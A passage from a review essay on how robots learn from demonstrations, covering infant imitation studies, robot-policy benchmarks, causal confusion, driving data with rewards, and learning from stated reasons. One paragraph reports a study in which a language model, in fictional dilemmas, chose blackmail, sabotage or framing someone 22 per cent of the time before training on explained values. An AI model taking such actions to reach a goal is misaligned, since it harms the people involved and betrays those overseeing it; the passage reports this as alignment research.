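Social motives probably contribute as well. In *Selective Imitation of In-Group Over Out-Group Members in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Buttelmann, Zmyj and colleagues (2013) found that 66 infants preferred to imitate an adult who had spoken their own language. *I wanna be like you* found no link between over-imitation and a preference for a person over a robot. However, this was a weak test because the infants in that study did not prefer the person overall.

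### When copying without understanding makes sense

Copying a step you don't understand is often sensible. Suppose an adult taps a box before opening it. Copying the tap loses the child 1 point for effort, and skipping it loses 50 points if the tap releases a hidden catch. The child should copy the tap whenever the chance that it matters is above 2 per cent. Children meet many objects whose workings they can't see, so copying unexplained steps would often serve them well.

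A convention may have no hidden mechanism to discover. Király and colleagues give the example of using a fork, which is the accepted way to eat even though eating by hand is easier and children prefer it. A learner that assumed people act efficiently could never work out the use of a fork from the goal of getting food into the mouth. Likewise, if someone sets a mug down with both hands because it is polite, a robot whose reward depends only on effort and spills would wrongly use one gripper.

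Some copied steps can do damage. If the laptop is now under the old arc, repeating the arc does far more harm than a wasted tap. A robot therefore needs a way to tell which parts of a demonstration are safe to keep, and the studies of children don't provide one. They support the view that people use goals selectively, sometimes dropping an adult's method and sometimes copying it in needless detail. But even in infants, several mechanisms could explain the same behaviour, so the studies can't show that a machine must represent goals as people do.

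The experiments also don't show that people learn from one demonstration because they infer purposes. The infants in the head-touch experiments had been pressing things with their hands for months before seeing the lamp, and the results don't separate the benefit of inference from the benefit of that experience. The tasks had a visible result, such as a light or a toy in a box, and none required a child to judge how far out of their way someone would go to keep coffee off a keyboard.

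## Tests of large robot policies trained on demonstrations

If months of practice explain much of what infants can do after one demonstration, a robot with enough practice might not need to infer anyone's purpose either. The largest robot policies are a test of this idea. They start from networks already trained on large amounts of images and text, then learn to copy the actions in very large collections of demonstrations.

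### How these policies learn

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, the state of the robot's arm and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next few movements. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. Engineers start with a vision-language model, a network with billions of parameters that has learned from images and text. They train it on large collections of robot recordings, and then on a few demonstrations specific to the task, objects, scene and robot.

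The robot training is behaviour cloning on a large scale. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, note that most of these models learn only the actions in a recording and ignore what the camera saw afterwards. Some, including π0 and its successor π0.5, use flow matching, which turns random numbers into actions. For a recorded action a and a random number x₀, the program picks a point between them,

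x = (1 − τ)·x₀ + τ·a

with τ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict a − x₀, the step from the random number to the action. If the person swung the mug 20 cm and the random number is 4, the halfway point is 12 and the right answer is 16. In use, the robot starts from a random number and follows the predicted steps to an action.

This calculation does not depend on why the person swung 20 cm. Any information the policy has about purposes must come from the instruction, the earlier training on images and text, or differences between the recordings.

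### Moving the objects

The most widely used test of large robot policies is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Recent policies succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see, so a policy could pass by repeating a memorised motion.

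The LIBERO-PRO paper introduces a benchmark of the same name that changes one thing at a time. The table shows scores from the benchmark's leaderboard, averaged over four groups of tasks, for π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an older and larger model.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
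| Positions of the objects | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| The task itself | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Zhou and colleagues also looked at how the robot failed. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, it moved almost exactly as before. It could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when the instruction asked for both.

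OpenVLA and π0 failed once the object had moved more than about 14 cm, and π0.5 failed at about twice that distance. Zhou and colleagues attribute π0.5's greater tolerance to its larger network and more varied training data.

They conclude that the high scores on LIBERO mostly reflect memorisation. The grasps at missing and displaced objects are good evidence for this. The nonsense instruction is weaker evidence, because a policy that always outputs a movement cannot refuse. In the demonstrations, each instruction also came with almost the same starting layout every time, so a policy could often identify the task from the layout alone.

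*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more kinds of change, with 10,030 altered tasks. The table shows success rates for π0, for OpenVLA-OFT (an improved OpenVLA) before and after extra training on varied demonstrations, and for π0.5. The π0.5 scores are from Tsagkas and colleagues.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 14% | 56% | 93% | 72% |
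| Starting pose of the arm | 6% | 22% | 30% | 77% |
| Wording | 59% | 81% | 86% | 87% |
| Lighting | 85% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Background | 81% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Image noise | 79% | 79% | 89% | 87% |
| Layout of the objects | 69% | 69% | 78% | 86% |
| All changes together | 54% | 68% | 80% | 85% |

LIBERO-Plus's layout scores are much higher than LIBERO-PRO's scores for moved objects, partly because LIBERO-Plus counts added clutter as a change of layout. Several models performed well with added clutter but much worse when the target was moved.

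Two further tests checked whether the models used the instruction. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the normal one on one group of tasks, and much worse only on the longest tasks. Fei and colleagues then changed both the instruction and the goal, for instance by replacing alphabet soup with tomato sauce as the target in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to do the original task instead.

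The extra training used more than 20,000 successful trajectories from varied scenes. It nearly solved the camera problem but did little to help with new starting poses of the arm. π0.5 handles those far better, so the weakness isn't inherent to learning from demonstrations.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have continued to rise. Yu and colleagues trained a policy to predict features of later camera images as well as actions, which raised its success from 77 to 81 per cent on a sample of 1,506 tasks. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model from OpenAI, reached 99.6 per cent on selected tasks through careful prompting alone. That model had no training on the demonstrations, so its score doesn't show whether more copying would get as far.

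### Rearranging the demonstrations

Singh and Kanjilal (2026) argue in *RageVLA* that policies fail because the training data tie what the robot should do to where objects happened to be, and that larger models won't fix this. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of each task in nearly the same layout, so a policy of any size can fit them without learning to distinguish the bottle from its usual position.

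Their remedy has two parts, and neither infers a reward. First, a program rearranges the human demonstrations. It cuts each one into phases such as approaching, grasping, carrying and placing, and assigns each phase to the object it acts on. It then moves and turns that object, and moves the gripper's path along with it:

new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

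The last two factors give the gripper's pose relative to the object, and the first converts it back to room coordinates. If the gripper originally came down 5 cm from the centre of a bowl, it again comes down 5 cm from the centre, wherever the bowl now stands. If the bowl has turned by 90 degrees, the approach turns with it. The program joins the phases with connecting movements, runs the result in a simulator, and keeps it only if it completes the task.

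The program also moves tasks to other rooms and tables, and a language model writes 20 paraphrases of each instruction. Almost none of the resulting 132,610 training trajectories have the objects in their original places. Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, and their program never deliberately swaps two objects, which LIBERO-PRO's position test does.

Second, the policy receives an explicit list of each object's identity, position and orientation, which a separate network extracts from the camera image. The network's typical position error is less than 3 mm. The policy learns by ordinary flow matching. The whole system has 0.21 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as π0.5.

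RageVLA succeeded 55 per cent of the time, averaged over changes of position and task. The best earlier model of this kind, π0.5, succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the other five succeeded between 0 and 4 per cent of the time. RageVLA still succeeded on 96 per cent of the unchanged tasks. When the target moved 28 cm along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for π0.5. Along the other axis, the rates were 50 per cent for RageVLA and 7 per cent for π0.5.

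A policy trained on so many layouts might still be replaying whichever memorised path fits best. To check this, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object on the list the position of the next one, without changing the camera images. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. A memorised motion would have worked in those layouts, so the robot must have been acting on the positions in the list. When they removed the list, success in the original layouts didn't change, but success in layouts where objects had swapped places fell to 69 per cent.

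Part of RageVLA's lead over earlier models comes from a flaw in how the benchmark is usually run. When LIBERO-PRO changes a task, the standard software takes the instruction from the task's file name, which stays the same. The robot may therefore receive the old instruction but be scored on the new goal. RageVLA received the new instruction, but Singh and Kanjilal couldn't establish which one the earlier models received. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5 received the new instruction and succeeded on 26 per cent of changed tasks instead of 1 per cent. RageVLA succeeded on 52 per cent, though π0.5 did slightly better on two of the four groups of tasks.

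In the same re-evaluation, π0.5 scored 27 per cent when objects were moved, so its average over both kinds of change is about 27 per cent. On these figures, RageVLA did twice as well as π0.5, not five times as well, which is still a large improvement for a system with far fewer parameters.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the varied data from that of the list of objects. RageVLA has also run only in simulation so far, where the simulator supplied the correct object positions for training. Still, the experiment shows that a robot can learn to cope with moved objects and, to a lesser extent, changed tasks by copying alone. This is good evidence that varied data can produce much of the generalisation people expect to come from inferring the demonstrator's purpose.

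Singh and Kanjilal also discuss an alternative to RageVLA called ASPIRE, in which a large language model writes and debugs a program for each task, using ready-made tools for perception and motion planning. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE comes close to full success under the same two kinds of change, though it was tested on its own set of layouts. In one comparison, the two most successful language models needed about an hour and $12 to $18 per task.

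The rearranging program depends on an assumption about purposes, as the mug example shows. If an engineer assigned the carrying phase to the coaster, the program would move the arc with the coaster and put the laptop anywhere. If the laptop landed 10 cm to the right of the line, the new "demonstration" would repeat the copier's mistake from the earlier table, but the program would keep it because the mug ends up on the coaster. Thousands of such examples would teach the policy to ignore the laptop. An engineer could make the program reject paths near the laptop, but only if they already knew what the arc was for.

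### Shortcuts

A policy trained on demonstrations can fail in a new scene for two reasons, and the benchmarks mainly test one of them. The policy may have learned a shortcut, relying on something that accompanied the right action in training but didn't cause it. Or the demonstrations may not have shown how the person trades one concern against another.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general form of the shortcut problem. Suppose a network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The same network drives well if someone covers the dashboard during training,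 because it then has to look at the pedestrian.

Testing the learner on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem, because the light still comes on when the driver brakes in those recordings. De Haan and colleagues showed this by adding the previous action to the learner's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, the learner with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better but scored fewer points when it played.

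A similar result comes from driving in a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove the car itself, it went only about half as far as the other policy and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this failure, in which a policy tends to repeat the previous action, the copycat problem.

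Guo and colleagues mention one paper that denies any confusion about causes and attributes the failures to feedback, in which the policy's own actions change what it sees next. The two explanations overlap, since a shortcut only causes failures once the policy meets situations where the shortcut stops working. Compounding error can produce such situations, and so can a change in the scene, such as someone moving the laptop.

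de Haan and colleagues treat the problem as a search for the factors that caused the expert's actions. Each of n factors is either a cause or not, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations. They train a single network with randomly chosen factors hidden, so that it learns a policy for every combination at once. The program then tries to find the right one in one of two ways:

- It runs some of the policies and compares their total scores.
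- It asks the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most.

The program summarised each Pong frame in 30 numbers, which gives more than a billion combinations. It therefore estimated how much each number helped on its own instead of testing every combination. This restored its Pong score to that of a learner without the misleading information. In the hopping-robot task, a few tens of trial runs were enough.

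The score has to reflect what the person cares about. If the mug robot's score counted only deliveries, the program might well discard the laptop's position as irrelevant. The person's answers would prevent that, provided the questions included a desk with the laptop in a different place.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change the starting state of the system, much as someone might rearrange the desk before each demonstration. Their method needs neither scores nor extra answers from the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a factor that really influenced the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

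RageVLA's random layouts apply the same idea on a larger scale. If the bottle is in a different place each time, the right action depends on where the bottle is and is no longer correlated with its usual position.

### Shortcuts on real robots

Tsagkas and colleagues found a clear case of a shortcut on a real robot arm. They trained each policy on two skills, each shown with a different object. In one scenario, the training data contained 16 demonstrations of turning a carrot by 90 degrees and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 cm. They then swapped the objects, for example by asking the robot to turn the banana.

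Each attempt earned one point for choosing the right object, one for choosing the right skill and one for completing the task. Averaged over four scenarios, π0.5 scored 95.8 per cent on the original pairs of object and skill but 38.2 per cent on the swapped ones. A robot that always chose the right object but never the right skill would score 33.3 per cent, and π0.5 mostly behaved this way. When asked to turn the banana, for example, the robot usually moved it back by 5 cm.

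The demonstrations couldn't rule out this behaviour, because the word "turn" always came with a carrot. Tsagkas and colleagues fixed the problem without adding any demonstrations. Their network processes the object's location and the skill's name in separate steps, and they often hid the detailed image features from it during training. It scored 91.7 per cent on the swapped pairs. In one scenario, the score fell from 94.4 to 58.3 per cent when the image features were not hidden during training, and to 55.6 per cent when the network processed the skill before the location. A well-chosen structure can therefore prevent a shortcut that the data allow, just as a short list of features ruled out a habit in the mug example.

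All four scenarios took place on a laboratory table. An unfamiliar home would change the objects, layout, lighting and camera view at once. Fei and colleagues found that two changes together did more harm than their separate effects would predict, so high scores on tests that change one thing at a time may overstate how well a policy would work in a home.

Guo and colleagues address this kind of gap by correcting the robot where it works. A person takes over when the robot is about to fail, and a small network learns the difference between the person's action and the one the large policy had planned. The small network can learn a shortcut too. If the policy plans to move 20 cm to the right and the person moves 20 cm to the left, the correction is −40 cm, counting right as positive. A network that receives the planned 20 cm as input can subtract it, but then it has to predict the person's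 −20 cm from the images alone.

One paper proves that when a small network learns from a person's corrections and is shown the large policy's planned action, it does exactly the same job as plain cloning, however many corrections it receives. With unlimited data it could still become a good copy of the person, but a few corrections aren't enough. The paper's solution is to hide the planned action from the small network, so that it has to build on the large policy. In a real-world test of inserting a plug into a socket, two hours of human data raised π0.5's success rate from 10 to 53 per cent. As in DAgger, the robot received only the person's actions.

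### Trade-offs that the data never reveal

Training on more layouts doesn't help if people with different preferences would act the same way in all of them. For example, two people might both dislike having coffee near a laptop, but the first subtracts 60 points for each centimetre closer than 30 cm and the second subtracts 200. On an open desk, both take the coffee past the laptop on the shorter side and stay the full 30 cm away, wherever the laptop stands. A policy could learn from a thousand such desks without finding any difference between the two people.

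Suppose boxes leave only two routes, one straight over the laptop and one 60 cm to the side. The penalty for the side route is 60² = 3,600 points for either person. The penalty for going straight is 30 × 60 = 1,800 points for the first person and 30 × 200 = 6,000 for the second. The first person would therefore go straight over the laptop, while the second would take the side route.

A policy cloned from the open-desk demonstrations has no basis for choosing a route. A robot that infers a reward can still infer only that the penalty is at least 60, but if it keeps track of that uncertainty, it can ask.

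LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus hardly test for failures caused by not modelling the demonstrator's reasons. LIBERO-PRO counts an attempt as a success if the scene reaches the goal state within the time limit. The instruction states the goal, and the score doesn't depend on what the robot passes on the way. A robot that carried a bottle of salad dressing just above someone's laptop would score the same as one that went around it.

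RageVLA's result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a robot needs an inferred reward to handle new positions or new goals. It provides almost no evidence about preferences, because the test didn't depend on them. The poor scores of earlier models aren't evidence that they lacked preferences either, since reaching for a bottle that isn't there is a failure to respond to the scene.

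Theoretical work also separates matching a demonstrator from improving on one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses causal diagrams to work out when cloning can match an expert's performance. It then extends the condition to inverse reinforcement learning, which can do better than the expert if the learner knows something about the form of the reward.

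### Adding a written reward to driving data

Driving is a better test of trade-offs, because drivers constantly balance safety against progress and recordings of human driving rarely include near misses. Lu, Fu and colleagues studied this at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). They had recordings of more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments.

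They trained a policy to do two things at once: act as the human drivers did, and earn a high reward in a simulator. The reward covers only safety. It subtracts points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle, and again when it comes within a metre of the edge of the road:

collision reward = min(distance to nearest vehicle − 1, 0)

Lu and colleagues used a reward that is −0.6 at 40 cm from another car and zero at a metre or more. They left every other aspect of good driving to imitation.

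The table compares policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. MGAIL is an adversarial imitation method related to GAIL that trains policies in the simulator.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
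| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than the best imitation method, but over all segments MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combined method. The reward therefore mattered most where human examples were scarce. Another of Lu and colleagues' results fits this. When they trained only on the hardest 1 per cent of segments, which left far less data, cloning failed in 7.7 per cent of the hardest test segments and the combined method in 3.6 per cent.

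The two methods also failed in different ways. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, MGAIL clipped another object 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 times for the combined method. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions because nothing in its training penalises them directly, and a small scrape hardly changes how human the rest of the drive looks.

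In fifteen of the combined method's failures, another car ran into the car it was driving, compared with six for MGAIL. The other cars in the simulator repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react, so some of those crashes might not happen on a real road.

This is evidence for telling a policy what to avoid, but not for having the policy infer it, because engineers wrote the reward and the system had no model of how drivers choose. The reward left out progress, and the combined method got less far than the human drivers. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe, though a large one made it worse. Someone still had to set the weight on progress, the same kind of number that the mug robot tries to infer from an arc.

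Researchers still combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Kapse's (2026) review of self-driving systems, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes training a policy on human driving and then refining it by trial and error with a reward. Kapse gives much the same reason as Lu and colleagues, that recordings can hardly cover every situation a car may meet. Some newer driving models also learn from written reasons for a driver's actions, which can include concerns that are rarely evident from the driving itself.

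## Supplying the reason in words

The person with the mug could say "stay away from the laptop". Suppose someone who avoids the laptop would say this half the time, and someone who swings wide out of habit would say it one time in a hundred. The sentence is then evidence for avoidance by 50 to 1, nearly as strong as a second demonstration with the laptop removed. But the robot can't tell from it how much the person cares, because the sentence fits a weight of 10 as well as a weight of 60. The robot still needs the 20 cm arc to work out that w is 40.

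### Telling the robot what to ignore

Masked IRL, the method Hwang and colleagues propose, combines words and motion. In their coffee handover, 19 numbers describe the scene at each moment: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, and seven for the positions of the person and the laptop and the height of the table. A neural network turns these numbers and an instruction into a reward, so one network can serve all 242 preferences. With few demonstrations, the network can learn a shortcut. If the person happened to sit on the left whenever the arc went to the right, the network may learn to reward distance from the person.

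To prevent this, the program asks GPT-4o, a language model, which of the 19 numbers matter for the instruction. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct answer keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop and marks everything else as irrelevant. This list is the mask. During training, the program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

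masking loss = sum of |reward with the noise − reward without it|

The network then minimises

maximum-entropy loss + λ × masking loss

where λ sets how strongly the mask counts against the demonstrations. Suppose the reward changes by 2 points when the person's position changes by one unit. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the reward by 1 point on average. Over the 21 moments of a demonstration, the masking loss is 21. A network that ignores the person's position pays nothing.

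The mask can't rule out a habit, because a habit depends only on the mug's position, which the mask keeps. The demonstrations have to rule it out, and they can because they cover 20 arrangements of the objects.

Hwang and colleagues tested how often the learned reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher in new arrangements. Masked IRL did up to 15 per cent better than a network that received the instructions without a mask, and that network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

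A simpler way to use the mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. This worked well when the researchers supplied perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. If a mask wrongly drops the laptop's position, the network receives only a zero in its place and can never learn to avoid the laptop. The masking loss only penalises the network for using that number, so demonstrations can still outweigh the mistake.

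Two experts also guided a real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. For preferences it had not trained on, the program picked the recorded trajectory with the highest learned reward, and Hwang and colleagues measured how far that trajectory fell short of the best one available. Masked IRL's shortfall was 45 per cent smaller than that of the network without a mask. With perfect masks it was 59 per cent smaller, so mistakes in the masks removed about a quarter of the possible gain. The robot chose among recorded motions and didn't plan its own, so these results are better evidence about the reward than about what the robot would do at a rearranged desk.

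### Vague and incomplete instructions

People often leave out the object of a command, saying only "stay away" when they mean "stay away from the laptop". Masked IRL then gives GPT-5 a description of the scene, the demonstrated path, and the shortest path between the same two points. The shortest path represents the route someone with no preferences would have taken. If it runs close to the laptop and the demonstrated path doesn't, GPT-5 can complete the command as "stay away from the laptop". If the demonstrated path also leads away from the table, GPT-5 can return both readings, and the program trains on both.

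The completed commands included the right one 76 per cent of the time. The table shows how this affected the masks. Precision is the share of the numbers a mask keeps that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that it keeps.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Low precision does limited harm, because the network can still learn from the demonstrations to ignore the extra numbers. Low recall is more dangerous, because the masking loss then trains the network to ignore something the person cares about. Still, Masked IRL with completed commands did 21 per cent better on new preferences than the unmasked network did with vague commands. The comparison slightly favours Masked IRL, because its training used the most accurate of five rounds of completions.

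A clear instruction can also be incomplete. Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" may care just as much about the colleague sitting to the right of it, but not mention her because keeping hot coffee away from people seems obvious. A correct mask for that instruction marks the colleague's position as irrelevant, so the masking loss penalises the network for learning to avoid her. The simulations didn't test this case, because their instructions described the features in the true reward. This seems to be the most serious weakness of the approach, since people leave out the reasons they think are obvious. A small λ would help if the demonstrations passed the colleague often enough.

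### Inferring the goal from a failed attempt

A model trained on text and images can also propose a reason when the demonstrator says nothing. In *TRACK-AND-COMPLETE*, Idrees and Choi (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot on single videos of people failing at a task, such as jumping onto a box. The setup resembles Meltzoff's test, in which toddlers finished what an adult had tried and failed to do.

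GPT-5 looks at frames from the video and infers what the person was trying to achieve. It then writes three candidate reward functions for that goal and estimates when the attempt started to go wrong. Another program reconstructs the person's movements and adapts them to the robot's body. Early in each practice run, the robot earns

task reward + 0.5 × reward for matching the person's motion

The second term fades out shortly before the point of failure, leaving only the task reward. The robot therefore copies the actions leading up to the failure but not the failure itself.

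The trained robots succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts at kicking a football into a goal and at walking along a log, 99 per cent at kicking a target, 76 per cent at the box jump, 56 per cent at a handstand and 42 per cent at a backflip. Robots trained on the task reward alone, which gave them the goal but not the person's motion, almost always stayed on their feet but never succeeded at any of the six tasks. Copying the person's motion therefore helped robots learn tasks that they did not learn from the reward alone, at least within the training they received.

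The backflip shows how a roughly right goal can produce the wrong behaviour. GPT-5 gave turning upside down a weight of only 0.05 in the reward and most of the rest to landing well. When the robot stopped copying early, it jumped backward and landed neatly without flipping. In the handstand, GPT-5 placed the failure at about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, but the robot did best when it kept copying until 6.7 seconds. By then, copying the person had brought it upside down onto its hands, so it only had to hold the pose.

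The goal, too, came only partly from GPT-5. Idrees and Choi wrote the success criteria by hand and used them to choose among the three rewards. They also picked videos whose goals were feasible in the simulator. There is little doubt about the aim when someone runs at a football, but the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 could tell from a video how far a person wants to stay from a laptop.

### Driving models trained on written reasons

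Engineers have collected written reasons on a far larger scale for driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model trained on 700,000 video clips, each paired with a short explanation of what the car did, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. The model writes an explanation before it produces a trajectory.

These explanations come from annotators, not the drivers. An annotator watches the two seconds before a manoeuvre and lists what might have influenced it, then watches the next six seconds and writes a reason for what the car did. This order keeps annotators from citing events that the driver couldn't have seen yet. GPT-5 labelled most of the clips in a similar way. Every label is therefore an onlooker's reconstruction, and an onlooker, like a robot learning from demonstrations, can mistake a habit for a reason.

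The labels were still useful. The table shows the average distance over six seconds between the human driver's path and the best of six predicted paths, for models with 0.5 billion parameters that also received the route.

| What the model learned to produce | Ordinary clips | Difficult clips |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.83 m | 0.99 m |
| Brief manoeuvre labels and path | 0.82 m | 0.93 m |
| Written reasons and path | 0.79 m | 0.87 m |

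About half the gain on difficult clips came from labels such as "steer left", which give no reason, and roughly the other half came from the reasons. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model with reasons left the road 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the model that learned only paths. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

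Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found no such benefit from explanations. They trained models on about 50,000 driving scenes, with and without explanations by GPT-4.1, and the two versions scored 92.56 and 92.58 out of 100 at planning three seconds ahead. A model that received neither images nor explanations scored 92.92. All three received the car's speed, past positions and destination as text, and removing that text from a model with images and explanations lowered its score to 54.56. The models had learned to extend the car's recent motion, much like the policies with the copycat problem, so explanations could add little on this test. That may be why *Alpamayo-R1* reports its largest gains on difficult clips, where recent motion is a worse guide.

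### Language models trained with and without reasons

The clearest comparisons come from language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It took such an action 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15 per cent, while examples that also explained the values behind the conduct reduced it to about 3 per cent. A dataset a tenth the size, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, worked equally well. The prompts used to produce the explanations also changed the rest of the response, so better answers may account for part of the gain. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) kept the demonstrations the same and varied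 the explanation. One model read documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another read documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Both then learned the preferences from the same demonstrations. The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

This effect can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose ships for trading runs after reading documents about a charter of fair principles. When every demonstration fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit, a model followed the charter in 90 per cent of later conflicts between the two. When 2 per cent of the demonstrations favoured profit, it followed the charter in only 13 per cent, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. Rules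 that the documents described but the final demonstrations left out also transferred weakly, and models complied with them at most 53 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tend to disappear after further training in reasoning.

These language-model experiments differ from robot motion in two ways. First, the developers choose the reason and write it down, so it doesn't have to be inferred from someone's behaviour. Second, the reason and the conduct are both text, and the model has already read a great deal about honesty and thrift. A robot has to connect "stay away" with positions, then decide how many centimetres of detour staying away is worth. The experiments show that identical demonstrations can generalise differently depending on the stated reason, which is what the mug robot needs, but they don't show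 that a motion policy would respond in the same way.

### Whether actions follow the stated reason

A driving model's explanation can also differ from the path it plans. *Alpamayo-R1* converted each planned path into simple manoeuvres and checked them against the model's explanation. The agreement score was 0.62 out of 1. Training that rewarded only good explanations raised their grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered the agreement score to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised the score to 0.85, and the paths also came closer to the human driver's.

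An explanation can agree with the planned path without having influenced it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some driving models produce both in parallel from the same image features, in which case the text may only explain the action after the fact. Researchers can test for influence by editing the explanation and seeing whether the path changes. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in a model's explanation with an incompatible one from another scene, its planning score only fell from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the car's past sideways movement. In every case they inspected, the explanation gave correct reasons for turning one way, but the planned path turned the other way.

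Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and influence separately in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. The table covers three models on the same set of driving events. The last column shows how much more the path moved when a language model rewrote the stated decision into a different one than when the decision was only paraphrased. This difference is given as a percentage of the change caused by blanking out all the cameras.

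| Model | Path ended on the stated side, left or right | Effect of rewriting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% |

AutoVLA's explanations matched its paths best, in 187 of 202 cases on a second set of scenes, yet rewriting them had the least effect on the path. The explanations and paths probably agree because both depend on the same inputs. AutoVLA's path changed more when the researchers deleted the explanation than when they reversed its meaning.

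The low agreement of the Alpamayo models may look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, but many of the stated manoeuvres are nudges around an obstacle. A car that nudges left and returns to the middle of its lane could end slightly to either side. The percentages in the last column also look small partly because blanking the cameras is drastic. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 64 cm on average and by about 2 m at its end, enough to matter on a road.

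It isn't obvious that a car should follow an edited explanation. If someone changes "nudge right because a truck is blocking the left" to "nudge left", a car that relies on its cameras rather than the text avoids the truck. In a more telling test, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene by digitally removing the object that a model's explanation had given as the reason. The new explanations never cited the object as present, but the new paths didn't always carry out the manoeuvre in the new explanation.

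Other models depend more on their written reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studies a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Reversing only the direction in the conclusion made the model's decisions worse, even though the description of the scene remained accurate. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that decides whether to intervene. Removing the reasoning made it intervene almost every time, but much of that effect came from disrupting the format. After controlling for format, the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect.

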